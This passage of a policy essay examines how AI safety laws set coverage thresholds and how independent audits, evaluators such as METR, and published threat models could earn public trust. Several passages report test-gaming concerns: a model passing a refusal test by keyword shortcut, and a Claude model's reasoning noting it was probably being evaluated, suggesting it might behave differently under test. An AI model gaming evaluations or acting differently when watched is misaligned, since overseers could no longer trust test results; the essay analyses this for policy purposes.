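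The rate could be much slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, 10^26 would fall only to about 2.8 × 10^25 in two years. The experiments left out companies' secret methods and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems by trial and reward, so they probably understate progress at the leading companies. An estimate from large models may in turn overstate what small developers can do, because many improvements help a great deal in huge training runs and hardly at all in small ones (Davidson, 2026,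 *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

Anthropic's figures suggest that the 10^26 threshold is already out of date. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) notes that the company's count includes the later stages of training, as SB 53's does. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so the public can only guess which ones fell below the threshold, as another user did in reply.

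If those totals match the way California counts, SB 53 doesn't treat most of the year's Claude models as frontier models. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models crossed the threshold, but the law requires reports on new models and serious incidents only for frontier models. It encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but doesn't require it. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods could publish nothing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says the law's main purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and the gap weakens that purpose too. A safety law that misses most of a leading company's models is also a serious problem for citizens who suspect the law is a decoy, whatever its drafters intended.

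Apart from gains in efficiency, a model can perform better when it gets more time to work on an answer, and none of that computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A model's risk also doesn't always match its size. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

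A fixed threshold also eventually covers too much. As computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier will one day train models with 10^26 operations. Critics raised this objection to SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, and its sponsors responded by adding a condition that the training must also cost at least $100 million. Limits on the key length of exported encryption became outdated in a similar way as computers improved.

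### Who may move the line

A fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of the danger over time, but a legislature that lets officials change it gives them the power that a sceptic worries about. A minister who can lower the threshold can extend the law to companies that the legislature promised to leave alone.

California's legislators faced this choice while writing SB 53. An earlier version let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation so that the bill kept up with the technology, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later analysis from the California State Assembly (2025) lists removing that power among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators replaced it with a yearly report on the definitions from the Department of Technology. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped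 a requirement for independent audits from 2030. These changes reassured people who feared too much power, but people who fear that the law is a decoy can cite each one as evidence.

The EU gave officials more discretion than California did. Its law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users. A small developer can therefore learn much less about its legal position from the EU threshold than from California's.

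Officials have so far used such powers sparingly. The Commission kept the 10^25 line in its July 2025 guidelines, but also gave 10^23 operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose, a figure that is not in the law. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting line at 10^26 and told the Commerce Department to update it. The department proposed keeping that number in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the proposal took effect. California's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

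In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain limits on computing power and on the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia then sold versions with slower connections in China, and a year later the department rewrote the limits to cover them. If the limits had been fixed in a statute, that gap would have stayed open until Congress acted. But discretion also lets a regulator loosen a rule. In 2025 the government blocked exports to China of another Nvidia chip, the H20, and then agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue, which made it look as if a company could pay to get around a national security rule.

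The figure itself is in dispute. In October 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, attacked Anthropic's draft bill for setting its threshold at 10^25 operations, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models and would favour well-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, because if most of its recent models used fewer than 10^26 operations, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below them.

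IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that Anthropic had called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

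Supporting a rule that hits your own company harder should count in the company's favour, but here it is weak evidence. Outsiders can't check the claim about efficiency because rivals keep their figures secret too, and a large company can afford a compliance team that a start-up can't. The disclosure is better evidence. McCandlish acknowledged that it put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and it showed critics that the law Anthropic had endorsed missed most of Anthropic's models.

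### Formulas and votes

A legislature could write the changes into the law in advance. A schedule might divide the threshold by a set number every year, so that nobody has discretion and every developer can see years ahead whether the law will cover it. Choosing that number is hard. Dividing by 6 each year would reduce 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years. One H100 could do that much computation in roughly a year, for some tens of thousands of dollars in rent. The law would then cover university groups and serious hobbyists, and if Davidson is right about small training runs, many of their models would be far from dangerous. Dividing by 2 would lower the threshold only to about 3 × 10^24 over the same period, which might leave dangerous models out.

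The schedule could follow the leading models instead. A US export rule of January 2025 did this for the files that make up a trained model, exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The next administration dropped the rule that May, before anyone could see how it worked. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a 2023 proposal for a national register of models, with a threshold just beyond the largest model at the time. Hadfield and her co-authors set the threshold where the government's knowledge ended, did not claim that danger began there, and expected it to move.

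That is a more honest explanation of a compute threshold than most laws give. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Legislators who admit that the threshold reflects uncertainty about the risk avoid a claim that sceptics could easily refute. The register would still have drawn other suspicions, because companies would have reported to the government in confidence and officials could have halted a model by suspending its registration.

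Another remedy is to require a vote on every change. SB 53 does this, and it directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that let developers know in advance whether the law covers them, and that outsiders can verify. Outside verification is a good standard for any trigger, but the 10^26 line fails it. Votes are also slow. If legislators act on the first report in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed SB 53. If the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would have fallen more than fiftyfold by then.

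A compromise would let officials raise a threshold on their own but require a vote to lower it. Regulators could quickly exempt companies that the law no longer needs to cover, but extending it to smaller ones would need public approval. This would suit people who fear an expanding state. People who fear that the rule is only for show would want the reverse, because industry could pressure regulators to keep raising the threshold.

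### Counting the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid the problem by regulating companies based on their spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models, so legislators would rarely need to revise the figure. A spending rule would cover a company whose efficient methods kept every model below 10^26 operations, as well as a laboratory with large investors and no sales, and nobody would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

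The FRONTIER Act uses such a trigger. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development and varies duties by developer size. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that also leaves out compute and sets two spending minimums, $100 million over the previous year and $5 million on at least one model.

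A company could try to spread its spending across subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because so few firms are involved. Checking a company's spending from outside is harder, since companies rarely separate spending on advanced AI from other research in their accounts. Still, auditors know how to examine spending, and they would not need access to the details of a training run.

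This trigger clearly addresses the fear that safety rules crush small rivals, because it exempts them. Large companies may still benefit from the rule overall. The FRONTIER Act would also replace differing state rules with one national standard, and a company with a billion-dollar research budget might gladly accept audits in exchange.

The main objection is that if efficient methods spread, a small developer could build a model that helps make a biological weapon and have no obligations under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this. They suggest that strict controls on who may use or possess powerful models might then be needed, and warn that these would threaten personal liberty. People who are wary of surveillance therefore have reason to want the problem caught early, while rules on a few companies might still be enough.

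### Waiting for a failed test

A rule could instead apply only to models that fail a published test, for example by helping a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. This would fit the law's stated purpose more closely than any proxy, since a harmless model would be exempt however much computing it used. The test also wouldn't become outdated as efficiency improves.

If finding a dangerous capability brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, because the public currently depends on the companies to discover what their models can do. They add that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers still disagree about which ones matter. A developer could also test badly on purpose, by giving the model too little time or poor tools.

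Companies have begun to discuss measures that are harder to avoid. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks. A citizen would also find it even harder to interpret than a count of operations.

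Combining a spending trigger with a test-based one would remove some of the incentive to avoid testing. Any company above the spending threshold would have to run the tests and publish the results, and stricter duties would begin only when a model failed. SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large frontier developers to explain publicly how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but each company sets its own pass mark and can revise it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. A pass mark in the statute would be harder to change. Much would still depend on who runs the tests, because some of the questions would have to stay secret, since a full list of what a weapon-maker needs to know is itself dangerous.

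A test also can't guarantee that small companies will always be exempt. If ordinary developers eventually match today's strongest models, their models will fail the same tests, and a rule based on how dangerous a model is will apply to them. Legislators have to decide whether the rule should cover these companies automatically or only after a new law. SB 53 takes the second approach. Its opening findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

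## Do independent audits convince people who distrust both regulators and companies?

Wherever a law sets its threshold or pass mark, someone has to run the tests and check that companies keep their promises. Citizens who suspect officials of hidden motives and companies of putting profit first won't want either to do this. An independent audit, done by a body the company doesn't control, is an alternative only if there is an auditor these citizens trust.

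Many Americans may not know whom they would trust to run advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI, 78% gave at least 6 out of 10 and 48% gave 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, people most often answered "none of the above". The researchers treat this as having no opinion, though someone who distrusts every option might also choose it. Among people who did choose an option, more than half picked a partnership, either multinational or between government and companies. Those who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. The question was about running AI, not auditing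 it, but the answers suggest that many people would prefer a body that no single party controls. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer that choice in their seven-country experiment, where proposals came from either governments or technology firms.

### Where independence can fail

Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their designs differ widely. The word "independent" therefore tells a citizen little on its own. In most audits, someone picks an auditor and someone pays it. The auditor then examines records, interviews staff or tests products, compares the findings with a standard and writes a report. A regulator, a court or a customer may act on the report. Independence can fail at any of these points:

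| Decision | How it can fail | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company hires a lenient auditor and drops a strict one | Somebody else assigns auditors at random |
| Who pays? | The auditor's income depends on pleasing the client | A fixed fee from a common fund |
| What may the auditor see? | The company shows only selected files or models | A legal right to records, staff and models |
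| Who may edit or delay the report? | The company cuts awkward findings as trade secrets | Narrow grounds for cuts, which the auditor can dispute in public |
| Who acts on the findings? | Nobody does | A regulator that must respond, or citizens who can sue |

A weak standard can also make an honest audit worthless. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to set its own AI policy and objectives. An auditor can confirm that a company has done so without learning whether its AI is safe. Citizens may not even be able to read the standard. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, and the licence barred them from sharing copies. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must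 have free access to European standards that EU law cites as a way to comply with it.

### Trusting a product and trusting a rule

Most experiments on AI audits have asked whether people trust a product or a company. In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents thought better of firms that had audits, but valued self-audits less than audits by outsiders. A law that relied on self-audits would therefore reassure people less than one that required outside audits.

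*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) tested a simpler signal, a label certifying that an AI system is trustworthy. In three studies, the label raised people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. Labels that also listed the principles behind the certificate worked better. After seeing labelled systems, people trusted unlabelled ones less.

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied the descriptions of invented companies. Following national or international standards raised trust, but explaining the technology clearly and acting on public feedback raised it more. Technical performance and data quality mattered less, apparently because participants assumed the product worked well enough for their purposes.

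None of these studies measured whether people believed that a certification law was sincere. Someone can be willing to use a certified chatbot and still think that certification exists to keep small developers out. They could point to the finding that a label lowers trust in unlabelled products, which benefits companies that can afford one. If certification costs start-ups far more than large companies, relative to their size, the label partly reflects a developer's wealth rather than its product's safety.

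The participants also couldn't check whether the label was accurate, so a careless certifier could presumably have raised their trust as much as a careful one.

### What election audits did for sceptics

Election audits are a better test of whether checks reassure people who suspect officials of hidden motives. After many American elections, officials or contractors recount a sample of the ballots. Since 2020, many Republicans have doubted that the official counts are honest.

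Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran experiments with 2,000 Americans. In one, everybody read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had left the result unchanged, and some of these were told that it had shifted the count by either 0.02% or 1%. Reading about the audit without a number made no difference to people's confidence. Those given a number were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, and the larger shift reassured them about as much as the smaller one. Neither number significantly raised their confidence that the election was accurate and secure.

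A conjoint experiment then asked people to choose which of two counties had the more reliable result. Publishing the audit's findings raised confidence the most, and keeping them from the public lowered it the most. Auditing 10% of ballots was better than auditing 1%. The number of errors, which ranged from 0 to 100 ballots, had no consistent effect. Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues also conclude in *Trust in the Count*, a later version of the study, that how an audit is conducted matters more than what it finds.

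Respondents overall preferred outside contractors to state or local officials as auditors, but this preference came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats trusted contractors less. The researchers attribute the split to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians had hired outsiders to review the 2020 election result. An independent auditor can therefore become associated with one party, which reassures that party's supporters but reduces trust among the other's.

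People can also approve of audits without believing what they show. A large majority of respondents, with little difference between the parties, agreed that audits detect errors effectively. Yet only 13% of Republicans thought that officials miscount fewer than 1% of ballots. The true figure is far below 1%, as Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) concluded from the audits themselves in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*. Many of the people whom the audits were supposed to reassure still distrusted an accurate count.

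Showing people an audit's evidence may help more than telling them it exists. In the experiment in *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, eligible voters who saw a graphic about one place's real audit became more confident in elections there, but not elsewhere. If AI audits work in the same way, a good report on one company would do little for trust in other companies or in the law that required the report. Case, Atkeson and colleagues write in *Election Transparency* that relatively little is still known about how audit information affects confidence.

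### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether independence makes audits more truthful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court required yearly audits of highly polluting factories from 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

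Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved 233 of them to the new arrangement:

| | Old system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
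| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated fee | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some factories under the old system, without using the results to judge the auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with the pollution in the air and water.

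Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories just below the limit, but the re-checks placed only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the factories where they were assigned and paid centrally, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit when the true share was 14%.

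Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one, and the dirtiest factories had reduced theirs the most. They had reason to take an accurate report seriously, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories at least once.

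Random re-checks are powerful because each falsified reading raises the chance that at least one will be re-checked. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But Duflo and her co-authors introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a generous fee without re-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and re-checks without random assignment would leave them wanting a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, though that comparison was not randomised.

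On 23 January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that had supported the study. The summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, from the research network J-PAL, says it is reasonable to expect similar results from similar reforms in other industries, but the researchers warned that the findings might not carry over.

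The Gujarat design suits citizens who distrust everyone because it doesn't depend on anybody's good character. The experiment shows how to make audits more trustworthy, but not whether the public would notice, because nobody surveyed the people living near the factories.

### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took nearly the opposite approach. It lets employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out many safety checks on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. This gave the FAA the help of engineers who knew the aircraft in detail, but Boeing paid them and their careers depended on its managers.

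The aircraft had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development Boeing gave the system much more control over the tail than its original safety assessment had assumed, and some FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft didn't learn how far it had changed. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

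Nobody had better access than Boeing's own staff, but they were not independent, and the regulator's oversight also failed. Hadfield and Clark note that before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the FAA, but a judge rejected the deal and prosecutors later dropped the case.

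The crashes also damaged trust among professionals. The EU's aviation regulator had usually relied heavily on FAA approvals, but it insisted on its own review before letting the 737 MAX fly again. Commercial flying in the United States had an excellent safety record for years under the same system of delegation. But even with a good record, a system that relies on a company's own checks can leave a serious fault hidden until people die, and AI regulators don't yet have any such record.

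### The new audits of AI companies

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, a requirement dropped from California's and New York's laws before enactment, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on companies' own documents to verifying them. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

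Illinois's way of choosing auditors resembles Gujarat's old system. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer must hire the auditor. The ban on financial interests stops an auditor from owning shares in its client, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The company also partly controls the law's standard, because it writes the framework.

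Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million a year, $3 million is about 0.6% of that revenue. A citizen who thinks the Attorney General is too close to the industry has no right to sue.

Two frontier developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

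| Arrangement | Who chose the outsiders | Control over what they publish | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The company | The public gets a summary and a redacted report | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | The company | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | No |

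Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed with the company, so a sceptic has reason to ask what it leaves out. A right to ask for delays could also matter, since a warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

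METR's earlier work shows how an evaluator can make redactions less suspicious. In its review of part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) published its original verdict and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see what the company's response changed. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR lists the private evidence behind the assessment, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tries to mark the conclusions that depend on it.

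In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks of AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company's redactions hid anything important to the report's conclusions. This assurance is useful to readers who trust METR, but those who don't have no way to check it.

### Evaluators with ties to the laboratories

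People who distrust AI companies have reasons to look closely at METR and other assessors. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and their respective founders, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, had both worked at OpenAI. Apollo Research received start-up funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2025, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

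These ties don't prove bias, and sceptics would disagree about which way any bias runs. People who suspect a decoy will worry that evaluators go easy on former colleagues and on companies that control their access. Those who think laboratories exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules will worry that an evaluator from the AI safety movement shares the laboratories' belief that AI could be catastrophic, and needs alarming results to justify its existence. Cutting financial ties would help with the first worry but would not change a shared outlook.

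The Gujarat results are only partly reassuring here. The same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, which suggests that money was the main problem. But an evaluator who sincerely believes that a model is dangerous, or safe, won't change their mind because somebody else pays the fee. Re-checks by people with a different outlook are a better remedy, since they show which conclusions rest on evidence and which on judgement.

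Excluding everyone with ties would rule out many of the few people who know how to test a frontier model, because they learnt the work at a frontier laboratory. MultiState points out that Illinois has left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise before its audits begin. Until more people are qualified, publishing each evaluator's funders, former employers and past verdicts would at least let citizens judge the ties for themselves.

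### Who should choose the auditors?

A government could license auditors. Licensing addresses incompetence better than bad motives, since Gujarat's auditors had certificates and still falsified their readings. It also gives power to officials whom sceptics may distrust, because they could license only friendly auditors. According to The Next Web, the federal bill that Anthropic drafted would not require a licence, which avoids that problem but lets anyone call themselves an evaluator.

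*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine audit systems to recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, which look inside a model, and that private auditors do many of the other checks under public oversight. Direct public involvement makes sense when the tests deal with state secrets about weapons. But people who fear surveillance would be uneasy about giving officials that much access to systems that millions of people talk to.

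Letting critics name an auditor would address the suspicion more directly, but the Arizona review of the 2020 election shows how this can go wrong. Republicans in the state Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a security firm whose chief executive had repeated claims of fraud, to recount 2.1 million ballots in the state's largest county. Its hand count confirmed Joe Biden's win there. A finding against the auditor's own side is unusually strong evidence, but Donald Trump kept disputing the result, and the episode seems to have left Democrats suspicious of outside auditors in general.

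Commercial arbitration offers a fairer model. Each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. For an AI audit, a civil liberties group and a group worried about catastrophic risks could each name an expert. The company's secrets would need protection. If experts with opposite suspicions signed the same finding, each side's followers would have a reason to believe it.

Hadfield and Clark propose a more ambitious scheme called regulatory markets. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve this, and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that fell short.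 Hadfield and Clark think competition would attract money and talent into safety testing and give rivals an incentive to expose each other's cheating.

The scheme lets companies choose and switch regulators, and Gujarat's factories used the same freedom to find lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than strictness, because the government would hold them all to the same outcome. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count car accidents, one of their examples, but the absence of a rare disaster is a poor measure of how well a private regulator works, just as it is for a safety law.

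They also concede that a market needs enough customers, and that two or three companies couldn't support one. Brookings estimated that California's law covers only about five to eight developers, so competition in such a market would be weakest at the frontier. The proposal also warns about governments that fail to supervise, as happened with the 737 MAX and with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Critics of Anthropic will notice that Clark, who co-wrote the proposal, is a co-founder of the company. The proposal dates from 2019, before Anthropic existed, but Clark worked at OpenAI then.

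The Gujarat design is also harder to apply when there are few companies. With eight companies and one audit each a year, re-checking a random fifth would mean one or two re-checks annually, too few to reveal a pattern of leniency. But with so few companies, a state could afford to have a second team repeat part of every audit. A central fund, financed by a levy on the developers, could pay both teams without letting any company choose who received the money.

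### What a passed test can show

Even a perfectly independent auditor can report only what can be found out. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that tests of AI models predict much less than tests of cars or drugs do. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a 50 km/h crash should also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory links what a language model does in a test to what it will do later. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to fit patterns in its data, and nobody can fully trace which patterns produce a given answer.

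Their example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, a model could pass by refusing any request containing that word. It could then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using the word. Adding more test questions makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

Testers who draw their questions from what real users ask can estimate how often a model will fail on similar questions, so Stanovsky and his co-authors go too far in concluding that no benchmark of any size can currently indicate future behaviour. But frontier safety laws mostly concern rare events and deliberate misuse, where attackers search for the questions that testers left out.

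Models may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a Claude model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being evaluated. Similarly, factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day. Unannounced re-checks are harder to arrange for an AI model, because the test itself can reveal that it is a test.

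A failed test is better evidence than a passed one. If a model guides a tester through a dangerous step, the tester knows it can, but if it refuses, a different request might still have worked. This should make citizens wary of any certification that a model is safe. It also suggests that an auditor's most useful power is to publish failures, which companies have the most reason to redact or delay.

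Auditors can check much of what an AI safety law requires without predicting anything. They can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, protected its model files, reported incidents on time and listened to staff who raised concerns. Because these are facts about the past, a second auditor can re-check them, as the engineering colleges re-checked the factories. The Illinois audits mostly cover this kind of question, so their findings could be quite reliable if the auditors are. They would show whether a company had followed its safety framework, but readers would still have to judge whether the framework was any good.

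## Does publishing the threat model help?

An auditor can tell citizens whether a company followed its safety framework, but citizens also need to know whether the law behind the framework addresses a real danger. A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, how large the harm would be and what evidence supports these claims. Publishing it lets sceptics compare the stated reason for a rule with what the rule does. The most useful threat models also name a finding that would lead officials to withdraw the rule. If no evidence could count against the stated reason, citizens may fairly wonder whether it is the real one.

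### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants developers to test new models for hacking ability before release, and gives attacks on hospitals as its reason. In general terms, its threat model might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Criminal gangs that already lock up victims' computers for ransom, but have too few experts to get into well-defended networks |
| Capability | A model that can find its own way through such a network without an expert directing it |
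| Steps to harm | A gang gets hold of a model with weak safeguards, uses it to break into a supplier that many hospitals share, and cuts the hospitals off from their records, so they delay treatment |
| Scale | Hundreds of hospitals at once, costs in the billions of dollars, and probably some deaths |
| Evidence | Tests on simulated networks, and the history of earlier attacks |
| Finding that would end the rule | The strongest available models, with safeguards off, repeatedly fail against networks defended as well as an ordinary supplier's |

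The example involves a supplier because an attack on one hospital would rarely be large enough to count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States, and its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost at about $3 billion. The case is evidence about the possible scale but not about AI, because the criminals got in with a stolen password.

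Citizens can now check whether the rule is consistent with the table. A duty to test the most capable models is consistent with it, but a duty to hand over customers' conversations about politics is not, and neither is an exemption for a large company with a highly capable model.

The last entry needs a number. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate p that still fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

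(1 − p)^n = 0.05

At 95% confidence, twelve failed attempts with no successes are consistent with a success rate as high as 22%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a regulator could probably afford.

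Publishing a threat model takes little effort, and an official with a hidden motive can write a plausible one. It becomes a more credible sign of honest motives if the official also gives up every power that the threat model doesn't justify and agrees in advance to act on the finding in the last row, because an official with a hidden motive would be less willing to do either.

### A reason that didn't match the record

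In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents suspected the question would discourage immigrants from answering, causing the places where they live to lose seats in Congress and federal money.

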